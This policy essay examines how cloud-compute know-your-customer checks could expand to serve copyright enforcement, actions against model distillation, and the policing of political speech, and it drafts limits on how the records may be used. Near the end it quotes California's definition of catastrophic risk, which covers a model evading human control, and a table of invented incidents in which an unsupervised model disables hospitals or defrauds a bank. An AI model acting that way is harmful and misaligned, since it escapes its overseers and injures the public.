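Film and music companies began campaigning for identity checks on the customers of internet infrastructure in 2020, three years before Egan and Heim published their design. They wanted to know who ran the pirate sites that gave away their films and songs. Many authors, artists and publishers have since complained that AI companies trained models on their work without permission. A cloud provider's customer records could help a good deal against pirate sites, but much less against AI developers.

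### What a copyright owner needs to know

To sue a site that pirates its films, a studio needs the name and address of whoever rents the site's servers. A KYC file contains both, along with the beneficial owner and payment details. But streaming takes storage and bandwidth and very little computation, so the site's account would fall far below any threshold aimed at developers of advanced models. The file would exist only under a scheme that covered ordinary hosting, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did for foreign customers.

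A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books usually knows whom to sue, but she needs to find out whether her books were in the training data and how the company got them. A compute KYC file records who rented how many chips and when. If one company trained on licensed books and another on pirated ones, using the same chips for the same length of time, their files would look alike.

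The outcome of a copyright case against an AI company can depend on how the company obtained its books. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, summarises a 2025 ruling against Anthropic. The court held that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

| What the copyright owner wants to know | Whether a compute KYC file contains it |
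|---|---|
| Who runs a pirate site | Only if the scheme covers ordinary hosting |
| Who trained a large model | Yes, but the developer is usually public |
| When and where the training took place | Probably |
| Which works the developer used | No |
| How the developer obtained them | No |

Where a model is trained sometimes matters, because copyright law differs between countries. In London, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training a model, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A cloud provider's records might have shown earlier where the training took place. Such records might also identify a developer who released a model under a false name. Few cases would require either use.

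### The European campaign

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to obtain a trader's name, address, telephone number, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or equivalent electronic identification before the trader can offer goods to consumers. Rights holders call such checks "Know Your Business Customer", or KYBC, and wanted the act to impose them on far more companies.

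While the European Commission was still preparing the act, a large group of rights holders asked it to extend the checks beyond marketplaces. Piracy Monitor's *European media industry proposes identity screening to EU* reports the request and compares the idea to banks' know-your-customer checks. A further letter to members of the European Parliament in November 2021, AIM's *Digital Services Act* (2021), said the checks "must apply to at least all hosting providers". AIM represents makers of branded goods, who wanted to catch counterfeiters. The music groups that signed included the international record-industry body IFPI and the British body BPI, according to Complete Music Update.

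The signatories pointed out that EU law has required online businesses to publish their identity since 2000, and that pirates ignore it. This argument is stronger than a general complaint about anonymity, because a commercial site has no right to hide its owner. But a host can't tell which customers are businesses without asking all of them, just as an American provider can't tell which are foreign.

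The campaign came fairly close to succeeding. In a February 2022 letter published by the German film body SPIO (2022), the film industry and its allies claimed majority support in the Parliament for a broad duty and cited a joint statement by Italy and Spain. But the final act confined the checks to marketplaces, though rights holders got other tools. The Council of the EU lists rules on orders against illegal content, which apply to all intermediaries, and a duty on hosts to act on notices.

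Copyright holders got part of what they wanted through the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law adopted in 2022. It requires domain registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including each registrant's name, email address and telephone number, and to verify it. Registries and registrars must also answer requests from "legitimate access seekers" within 72 hours. These can include private parties with a legal basis for their request, so a studio may be able to use records that lawmakers required for cybersecurity. However, the duty does not extend to data on whoever rents a site's servers.

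Rights holders kept asking for more. Mercuriadi, the EU affairs director of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large Hollywood studios, summed up the argument in a slide that read "NO CUSTOMER = NO CASE". TorrentFreak's *IPTV Anti-Piracy Demands Are Bad For ISPs* reports another set of demands, which called for both "robust" checks by hosts, VPNs, app stores and content delivery networks and the removal of pirated live broadcasts within 30 minutes.

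### What Hollywood asked the Commerce Department for

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) answered the Commerce Department's 2021 request for advice on President Trump's order against foreign hackers. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* quotes its submission, which counted "operators of piracy sites and services" among malicious cyber actors and said they "almost always misrepresent their identity". The quoted passages give no figures, and the MPA has an interest in making this claim, but pirates have an obvious reason to lie about who they are.

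The MPA wanted providers to verify every customer, American or foreign, and to keep the details accurate for as long as the account was open. Providers would have to close the accounts of customers who gave false details and didn't correct them, and would be fined if they failed in their duties. The rule would cover web hosts, domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges, among others. The MPA also asked for a tool that outsiders could use to report customers they suspected of giving a false identity, which would have let a studio prompt an identity check without going to court.

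Within months of a government proposing customer checks against hackers, a copyright lobby had a plan to extend them in all four of the ways a scheme can widen. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* gave the plan some support, urging the government to consider wider business-customer duties. But the centre wanted only minimal checks at the start, because the overwhelming majority of accounts belong to law-abiding users.

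The 2024 proposal matched some of the MPA's requests. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server. It excluded domain registration and did not require full verification of Americans. The bureau may have chosen the covered services because hackers use them too, so the match does not show that the MPA persuaded it.

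Hosting companies objected that the definition had no clear limits. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited the MPA's argument that web hosting and domain registration were cloud services, and replied that under this reading, anyone starting a blog would have to pass an identity check. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, said many Americans would have to send a passport to prove they were exempt, because foreign residents can get driving licences too and a licence therefore wouldn't be enough. Providers would probably keep copies of the documents, including those of journalists and dissidents, to satisfy auditors. The group asked that providers promptly destroy the documents after each check.

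The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that large stores of customer data would attract government orders and hackers. These groups were responding to the government's proposal, not Hollywood's, but their objections apply more strongly to a rule requiring everybody to be verified.

### Subpoenas for names and for training data

American copyright owners can already demand customer records. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders a service provider to identify an alleged infringer. The owner doesn't have to file a lawsuit first, and no judge reviews the request. The owner must swear to use the information only to protect copyright. Appeals courts have refused to enforce these subpoenas against companies that merely carry internet traffic, but the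 law is more likely to apply to a company that stores the infringing files.

TechNadu's *Cloudflare Under Pressure to Unmask the Operators of 24 Pirate Sites* describes such a subpoena to Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver and protect their pages. The subpoena sought names, payment information, account histories, telephone numbers, and internet, email and physical addresses. Customer files under the 2024 proposal would contain almost all of this information. TechNadu doubts that Cloudflare's records were accurate, since pirates often sign up with forged documents or through other people. KYC would make the answers to such subpoenas more reliable, even if Congress did not mention copyright.

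The Stored Communications Act limits the sharing of customer records only with governments. Critics of the 2024 proposal cited the Act against the proposal's reports to the Commerce Department, but it protects customers less against copyright owners, because providers may give private parties those records, though not the contents of communications. Unless a compute KYC law added its own restriction, a copyright owner could seek the customer files as soon as they existed.

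The 1998 power is poorly suited to AI training because the copyright owner has to identify the infringing material and its location, which an outsider can seldom do for a dataset inside a private cloud account. Senator Peter Welch proposed the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in 2025 to fill this gap. It would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work obtain a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over its training records.

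Other rules on training data also apply to developers, such as California's AB 2013, which requires them to publish summaries of the data they used. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal draft would override AB 2013 for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. Lawmakers have good reason to leave cloud companies out of these rules, since providers do not readily have information about customers' training practices, as the technology trade association CCIA (2024) told the Commerce Department.

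### Distillation and trade secrets

American security policy has meanwhile taken up a complaint about a different kind of copying, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. For example, a company might send millions of questions to a rival's model and use the answers to train a cheaper one. AI companies often distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid customers from using distillation to build competitors.

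Distillation differs from ordinary copyright infringement, and Tiwari argues that it isn't clearly illegal. American copyright requires a human author, so it generally doesn't protect a model's answers. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. This may include a model's weights, but it is hard to argue that answers a company sells are secret.

Tiwari sees a possible argument against distillers in a case about an insurance database, where the defendants had a hacker copy 43 million quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that taking quotes on that scale by bot could be improper, even though anyone could look one up. A distiller, however, may be a paying customer with express permission to ask questions. Breach of contract is easier to prove, but the contract doesn't bind someone who buys the answers from a middleman.

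Officials use less careful language. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House head of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him condemning covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology". Kratsios did not say how the government knew. A House committee report called for the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

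Compute KYC would not catch much distillation, because the evidence is in the user accounts at the company whose model was copied. Johnson's July article repeats Anthropic's claim that a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. The cloud provider that rented out the chips for training the copy would have seen an ordinary training run. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers, possibly in Thailand. Customer records could help confirm this, but the offence would be a breach of export controls.

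Two bills in Congress would punish foreign distillers of American AI models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the BLADE Act, which senators from both parties introduced in August, would have the government publish a list of offenders and then impose export controls and financial sanctions on them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, wants Congress to narrow the model-theft bill's definition of prohibited conduct and protect legitimate research.

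The bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October 2026, is milder. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define a distillation attack and develop voluntary standards for preventing one. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, says the definition must distinguish attacks from the sharing that open models depend on. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, complained that rivals can copy American models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. The other, George Whitesides, said that keeping adversaries from stealing progress would allow more time to build safeguards. Whitesides's reason is close to preventing catastrophic risk, while Harrigan's is mainly about money and national advantage.

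The bill gives nobody access to cloud customers' files. However, MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that NIST could consult companies that provide substantial computing infrastructure. Because distillers use false identities and resold accounts, customer verification would be an obvious recommendation for the standards to include. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

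### From stolen models to copied books

Customer checks meant to prevent catastrophes could plausibly expand to cover the theft of AI models, since a stolen model might be dangerous. Officials already describe such theft as a loss of intellectual property, which also includes copyright. An author could then ask why the government protects the answers of Anthropic's models but not the books those models were trained on. Both of Johnson's articles discuss the complaints about distillation alongside creators' lawsuits against American AI companies.

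The wording of the bills makes that step harder. All three target foreign entities, mostly from a short list of hostile countries, so they wouldn't cover an American company that distilled another American company's model. Tiwari wants Congress to cover such cases with a narrow law against large-scale extraction. That would turn a security measure into a rule for commercial disputes, but it still wouldn't protect novels. The AI companies that want protection from distillation are also defendants in copyright suits, so they have good reason to oppose a definition of theft that covers their own training.

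### Which kind of widening is likely

The most likely change is to who may use the information. Copyright owners can already use subpoenas, so they would not need a new statute to request a compute KYC file. Under a high threshold, they would seldom do so, because the file would mostly identify companies they already know about, without the other facts they need.

Copyright owners would gain much more if the scheme covered more customers. They have failed to get customer checks for hosting in the EU, and in the United States the rule that came closest never took effect. Copyright alone is unlikely to bring ordinary hosting into a scheme against AI catastrophe. But if officials lowered the threshold to catch hackers, the scheme would cover pirate sites too, and copyright owners would get useful records without having to persuade officials themselves. They would also be well organised to lobby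 for keeping the change. The Motion Picture Association (2025) says its anti-piracy alliance draws on more than 50 media companies.

Lawmakers in the United States seem unlikely to openly make copyright enforcement a purpose of customer checks. This is somewhat more likely in the EU, where the campaign for business-customer checks once claimed a parliamentary majority. The least likely extension is a requirement that cloud providers record what data their customers train on. It would be expensive and intrusive, and lawmakers who want that information can demand it from the developer.

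The demand for customer checks on hosting is well documented, but there seems to be no public case of a copyright owner seeking records of AI chip rentals. There also appears to be no count of how often copyright subpoenas go to cloud companies, or of how many of the names obtained through them are false. If most of those names turned out to be genuine, the MPA's case for stricter checks would be much weaker.

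## Disinformation and political speech

US officials have already cited disinformation as a reason to check who uses computing power, in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers and again in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule. Both measures were aimed at foreigners. Covering Americans' own political speech would go far beyond either measure, but a scheme could expand that far gradually through a series of changes to its definitions.

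### How the definition could stretch

Suppose a law meant only to prevent mass-casualty attacks requires cloud providers to identify anyone who trains a very large model. To use those customer records against foreign propaganda, officials would need a broader definition of a security threat. An American agency could broaden the definition itself if the law let the agency set it. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary decide which models were capable enough of malicious use that they had to be reported. Investigators looking for foreign propaganda would search the records for customers' nationality, beneficial owners, sources of money and log-in addresses.

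According to a US indictment of February 2018, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, rented servers in the United States to hide the Russian origin of its posts about American politics. It also opened PayPal accounts in the names of real Americans whose identities it had stolen. A customer check by the server provider might have exposed the operation, or it might have recorded a victim of identity theft as the customer.

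Officials might then go beyond foreign groups and pursue any organised group that hides who is behind its messages. Facebook already bans this on its own site, calling it "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Security agencies have less authority over citizens, so prosecutors, election officials or communications regulators would probably make the decisions. They would want to know which accounts are linked, for instance by one bank card that pays for forty servers.

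Regulators have already turned to customer checks in response to political disinformation. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent voters phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million and agreed to follow know-your-customer principles. This seems a reasonable use of the checks, because the offence was falsifying the caller ID and the commission did not have to rule on anyone's opinions. Checks that applied only above a high compute threshold would not have covered Kramer, since cloning a voice takes very little computing.

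The largest change would come if officials targeted ideas rather than deception. The definition might then refer to extremism, or to claims that undermine trust in the government. In practice the executive would decide what counted, at least until a court intervened. Chip hours would be almost useless for this purpose, so officials would want the names, home addresses and payment details of people who host a dissident website or run a chatbot for a protest movement.

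These boundaries are hard to keep because officials often have to guess who is behind a message. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter looked like a Russian operation, though they admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Prosecutors later used the laptop that the emails came from as evidence in court. Under a scheme aimed only at foreign propaganda, an official who shared that suspicion could have asked for files on Americans spreading the story.

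### Why a name is not enough

A cloud provider's customer file and billing data do not show what a model wrote or which books a developer trained it on. To police content, officials would have to inspect the customer's work or connect the file to information from another source.

Cloud providers can't easily inspect what their customers are computing. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, and that the large providers also offer confidential computing, which isolates data inside protected hardware even while the chips process it. Amazon designed its version so that its own staff can't read the customer's data. A government that wanted to screen workloads for false stories would have to forbid these protections or make providers build a way around them. Hospitals and banks that rent the same machines would lose the protections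 too.

Connecting the KYC file to a social media platform's data would be much easier. Suppose an anonymous account posts about a strike. The platform's logs show that the account connected at 14:05 from an internet address belonging to a cloud provider. The provider looks up who was renting the server at that address and finds the customer's name, home address and beneficial owner in the KYC file, without anyone having to decrypt anything. India's 2022 order already makes providers record the internet addresses they assign to each customer. The method fails if the renter is a VPN company with thousands of users, unless that company also keeps records.

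Public websites need even less, because anyone can read them. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, after sending it 98 examples of posts that Amazon said encouraged violence. Amazon already knew who its customer was and based its decision on the posts. But when officials have read a site and want to know who runs it, they do need the customer file.

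### When bank records reached political activity

Cloud companies have little history of this kind, but banks have some. In early 2022 truck drivers and others protesting against pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act. An economic order issued the next day told banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and others to stop dealing with anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the banned assemblies. These businesses also had to report those people's property and transactions to the police or the intelligence service. The businesses needed no court order, and customers could not sue them for complying in good faith.

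The Royal Canadian Mounted Police gave banks the names of prominent protesters and of people whose vehicles were blocking the streets, and the banks checked the names against their customer records. A finance official told a parliamentary committee that institutions had frozen 206 accounts and other financial products worth C$7.8 million within about a week. The police said they never gave banks a list of donors, although the measures were broad enough to cover people who donated after the measures took effect.

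The government revoked the emergency on 23 February. A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for declaring it. But the Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable and that the demands for bank information breached the protection against unreasonable searches in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling that the declaration was unreasonable in January 2026.

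The order also brought crowdfunding sites and some payment companies under the rules against money laundering, and in April 2022 the government made that change permanent by ordinary regulation. These businesses still had to check their customers after the freezing of protesters' accounts ended, which had lasted little more than a week. The government had a reason for extending the checks that was unrelated to the protest, since criminals can also move money through these companies.

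While investigating the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, the FBI obtained information about some people with no known connection to the violence. According to a March 2024 report by the Republican staff of a House subcommittee, Bank of America gave the FBI, without a warrant or subpoena, a list of customers who had used its cards around Washington at the time. Fox News had put the number of customers at 211. FinCEN also circulated suggestions to banks for finding suspects, including searching payment messages for words such as "MAGA" and "Trump".

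American law lets a bank report a possible crime on its own initiative and shields it from lawsuits for doing so. The bank said it had acted lawfully. According to the subcommittee, the FBI withdrew the list because it contained no allegation of a federal crime. The report is partisan, though it draws on testimony and records. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the customers affected.

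In August 2025 President Trump condemned this episode in an executive order on fair access to banking. Seven weeks later, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he signed a memorandum ordering the Treasury to trace the funding of political violence and advise banks on reporting suspicious payments. The memorandum associated such violence with beliefs including anti-capitalism and hostility to Christianity. Both the memorandum and the FBI's 2021 search were formally about violence, but they endanger lawful politics through the signs investigators use to decide whom to look at.

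### Identity checks for chatbot users

A cloud provider may be unable to see what a customer's model writes, but the company that runs a chatbot can usually read every conversation. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require many chatbot users to prove that they are adults. It is a child-safety measure and places no duty on cloud providers, but it could link verified identities to the content of conversations, which a compute KYC file lacks.

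Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in October 2025. Their original version would have required people to create an account and prove their age to use nearly any chatbot, including those used for homework. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0, after an amendment limited the age checks to "AI companions", according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Some coverage mistakenly described the original version as the one the committee had passed.

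The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user, for example by showing affection or staying in character. Minors could not use one, even with their parents' permission. Adults could prove their age with a government document, or with age information that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from such a document. Companies would freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check, and would repeat it periodically.

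The sponsors' case rests on harm to children. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving minors, and described teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Several bereaved parents attended the committee's vote. Senator Blumenthal argued there that social media had shown what happens when companies regulate themselves, and in the video from his office he said he was "done with 'trust us'". Asking users for a date of birth doesn't keep children out, so a ban on minors needs a stronger check.

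The digital-rights group EFF accepts that some chatbots have behaved badly towards vulnerable users and that the amendment improved the bill. It mainly objects that every listed method leads back to a person's legal identity. Millions of Americans lack current identity documents or an account at a major bank, and others would give up the service rather than hand over such details. NetChoice, a technology trade group cited in IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), warned that stores of identity documents would become "honeypots" for hackers. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but had concerns about data security.

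Whether the narrower bill would end anonymous use depends partly on how companies verify age. An app store could confirm that someone is over 18 without giving the chatbot company a name. The user's account would still be tied to a verified adult, and an investigator with access to both companies' records might be able to match the account to a name. The original bill would have covered almost anyone asking a chatbot about politics, while the amended version covers companion chatbots, which it defines loosely. EFF fears that the definition could include a customer-service bot that responds to a caller's frustration. Because penalties run up to $250,000 per violation, a cautious company might check all its users.

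The bill has better safeguards than most proposals for checking cloud customers. Companies could not share the age-check data with any other entity, or keep it longer than needed to verify age or comply with the act. The attorney general could not write regulations adding duties beyond those in the act, and the committee removed a clause giving the attorney general a special subpoena power. But the restrictions on sharing cover only the age-check data, not the conversations, which may contain a person's views on a war or an election.

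The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May and had apparently not received a floor vote by the start of December. Senators hope to pass other child-safety measures through the annual defence bill, but *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) does not mention the GUARD Act among them. The Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts. Thirteen of its twenty Senate sponsors are Democrats, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so someone may well reintroduce it.

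Age checks could spread without a federal requirement. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked on 30 September, expressly does not require them. But Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* cites the Congressional Research Service's view that companies might adopt them anyway to comply. States are moving faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, though not all involve age checks.

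### What the First Amendment protects

The US Supreme Court has protected anonymity in politics since the civil rights era. Alabama had demanded the names and addresses of local members of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and a state court fined the association $100,000 for refusing. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the justices unanimously sided with the association because members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced threats, and forced disclosure would have driven people out of the group as effectively as a ban.

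In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign literature. Ohio had used the law to fine a woman $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The state argued that it needed names to catch fraud and libel, but the Court answered that Ohio could punish fraud directly without making every honest pamphleteer sign. The Court would probably reject a law to identify everyone who uses AI to write about elections for the same reason.

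The most useful case for judging a customer database is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to file the names of their major donors in case fraud investigators ever needed them. Officials had seldom used the filings to start an investigation, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on the internet. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a state must fit such a demand closely to its purpose, and it called California's collection a "dragnet". Two county prosecutors now defend the federal register of company owners by arguing for collecting records before anyone knows which will matter. After this ruling, that argument is weaker when the records reveal political associations.

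A general rule on cloud customers would be easier to defend than any of those laws, since renting a server is a commercial transaction and most renters have no political purpose. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules, though Justice Powell warned that "financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs." The Court dismissed as premature the American Civil Liberties Union's fear that the government would learn who the group's supporters were. A challenge would therefore be strongest after officials had already collected the records and begun to use them politically.

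Foreigners have less protection. The Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the customers of a data centre in Finland could hardly rely on *McIntyre* against the November 2026 rule. But Americans have a right to receive foreign messages. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Foreigners living in the United States also have speech rights, although a check based on nationality would single them out.

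Companies can claim free speech rights, but governments routinely make them report facts about their business. Lu argues that cloud providers would probably have to report neutral measurements, such as how much computing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. Lu thinks they could resist having to judge whether a customer's model was dangerous. They would have a stronger case against an order to write decryption tools, since courts have treated computer code as expression. No court appears to have tested this free speech argument on compute rules. If it succeeded, it would do much more to protect the content of customers' work than to keep their names private.

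The Constitution also restrains only the government, so a provider can voluntarily hand over customer records unless a statute or contract forbids it. The Supreme Court lowered the barrier to compulsory checks as well in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites and treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping children out. Supporters of the GUARD Act can cite that case, but opponents can reply that the material in Texas was already unlawful for minors, while most chatbot conversations are not.

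### Russia and other countries

Russia already requires customer checks for any amount of computing power. President Putin signed Federal Law No. 406-FZ on 31 July 2023, and its hosting rules took effect that December. Russian law defines a hosting provider as anyone who supplies computing power for placing information in a system permanently connected to the internet. Providers must notify the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, and since 1 February 2024 only those on its register may provide hosting in the country. They may serve only customers who have passed an identity check, for instance through the state's online services portal or its biometric system, and must meet the security services' requirements for surveillance equipment.

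The law has no threshold, so it covers a blogger with one small server. Since March 2022 Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities call false information about the army. An official who finds a critical public website can ask the host who rents the server. The government doesn't need to monitor workloads, because another law already makes the content a crime. There seem to be no public figures on how often the police have used hosts' records in this way.

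Russia's law shows what a government can do with customer checks on ordinary hosting. It isn't evidence that compute KYC spreads, because Russia did not start with a narrow safety scheme and widen it. Russia's constitution also bans censorship, but its courts don't enforce the ban against the government in political cases. China also makes internet companies verify their users' real identities. Since January 2023, it has specifically required companies whose AI tools generate or alter text, images, audio or video to do this before they let a user publish anything.

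South Korea, by contrast, began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post in 2007. In 2009 it lowered the threshold for the main sites from 300,000 daily visitors to 100,000. In 2011 hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

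## Purpose clauses and limits on sharing

South Korea's Constitutional Court ended an identity scheme after it had run for five years. A legislature worried about customer checks can act earlier by writing into the law what the records are for and who may see them. Such limits vary widely in strength, though weak and strong ones can be worded similarly.

### Four kinds of limit

The weakest kind of purpose clause is a statement of aims. Suppose a compute KYC law begins, "The purpose of this Act is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI." Like the preamble to the November 2026 rule, that sentence may help a judge interpret the law, but it forbids nothing, so a detective with a subpoena for a customer's file can ignore it.

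A limit on the power to make rules is stronger because it binds the agency in charge. The law might let the Commerce Department demand customer information only to detect the training of very large models. If the department demanded files on everyone who rents a web server, a provider could ask a court to strike down the demand, as a Texas court struck down FinCEN's rule on home purchases. But this limit controls only what the department makes providers collect, and doesn't stop anyone from using a file once it exists.

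A use restriction forbids any use or sharing that the law does not list. It can bind the provider, the agency and anyone who later receives the file. But it is weak if the law names no consequence for breaking it, because an official may then risk only a reprimand, and the customer may never find out.

The strongest limit is a use restriction with consequences for breaking it. Courts can exclude evidence that officials obtained unlawfully, customers can sue for damages, or prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Exclusion gives police a reason to obey when they want a conviction, but not when they only want to identify someone. Customers can sue only if they learn of the violation, and criminal penalties require a government to prosecute its own staff.

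Courts also make exceptions to rules that exclude evidence. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location records, the trial judge found that a police warrant "plainly violates" constitutional rights but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

### A model clause

A short clause of the strongest kind for compute KYC might read:

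> No provider, agency or other person may use or disclose customer records collected under this Act except to prevent or investigate a catastrophic risk. This applies despite any other law that permits or requires disclosure. An agency that wants a record must name the customer and satisfy a judge that the record is likely to serve that purpose. No court may admit evidence obtained in breach of this section. A customer may sue anyone who breaches it, and a wilful breach is a crime.

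If a film studio sends a provider a copyright subpoena for the name of whoever runs a pirate site, the provider must refuse to hand over the KYC file, because the clause applies "despite any other law". Without those words, a court would have to decide whether the copyright or KYC statute prevailed.

The studio could still get the customer's billing name, which the provider would hold even without a KYC law. Extending the clause to billing records would take away access that copyright owners and the police already have. Leaving those records out keeps access as it was before the scheme, but only if the provider stores the verified details separately. If it checks a passport and then corrects the name on the account, the studio can get the verified name anyway.

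A judge should refuse a cybercrime unit's request for the file on a gang that steals credit card numbers, but grant its request for the file on a customer who seems to be training a model to attack power stations. An attack on a group of hospitals is harder to judge, because on the first day nobody knows whether it will harm a few patients or hundreds. If judges approve every request in which mass casualties are conceivable, the clause will cover much ordinary hacking, but if they wait for casualties, the records will come too late to prevent them.

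The model clause would also override the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, which lets a provider disclose records at once when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Lawmakers would probably want to restore that exception for KYC files. If they do, they should require the agency to justify each use to a judge within a few days. Otherwise, officials could call a case urgent whenever they expected a refusal.

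An official who wants to know who hosts a protest group's website has no grounds to give the judge, so the official might ask the provider informally, much as the FBI got customers' names from Bank of America in 2021 without a subpoena. Unlike the Constitution, the clause makes it unlawful for the provider to help. But the group can't sue over a disclosure it doesn't know about, so the law should also require the agency to notify customers once secrecy is no longer needed. Even then, an official could use the file as a tip, find the same facts elsewhere and never mention where the search began.

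### How the definition sets the width

The scope of the model clause depends on how the law defines "catastrophic risk." California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced models already defines the term. Legislators drafting a customer-check law could easily copy that definition, although California's law is not itself about customer checks.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or committed a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An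 analysis for the California Assembly lists the crimes as murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretence. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity.

The table applies this definition to some invented incidents, each of which was foreseeable.

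| Incident | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes |
| The same, but the pathogen harms 40 people and little property | No |
| A model acting without supervision disables hospitals, and 60 patients die | Yes |
| Hackers direct a model throughout the same attack | Probably not |
| A model acting without supervision swindles a bank out of $1.2 billion | Probably |
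| A company trains a model on pirated books worth more than $1 billion | No |

Whether a large cyberattack qualifies therefore depends on whether people supervised it, as well as on the damage. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread through companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. If Russian officers repeated the attack with code from an advanced model, it would still seem to fall outside the definition because people supervised it, even though the losses could be ten times California's threshold. It is also unclear whether lost sales, a large part of NotPetya's cost, count as loss of property.

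The words about oversight make more sense in a law about developers, which deals with what models do by themselves, than they would in a law about customers, because customer checks are meant to find people who might misuse a model. Someone drafting a KYC law would probably delete those words, and a cybercrime unit could then ask for files on any hackers who used AI and might cause a billion dollars of damage.

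The dollar threshold is the loosest part of the definition, since a financial crime that injures nobody can count as a catastrophe. The threshold alone would not exclude copyright claims either, as Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Copyright falls outside SB 53 mainly because it is not on the list of conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) that infringement is not the same as theft.

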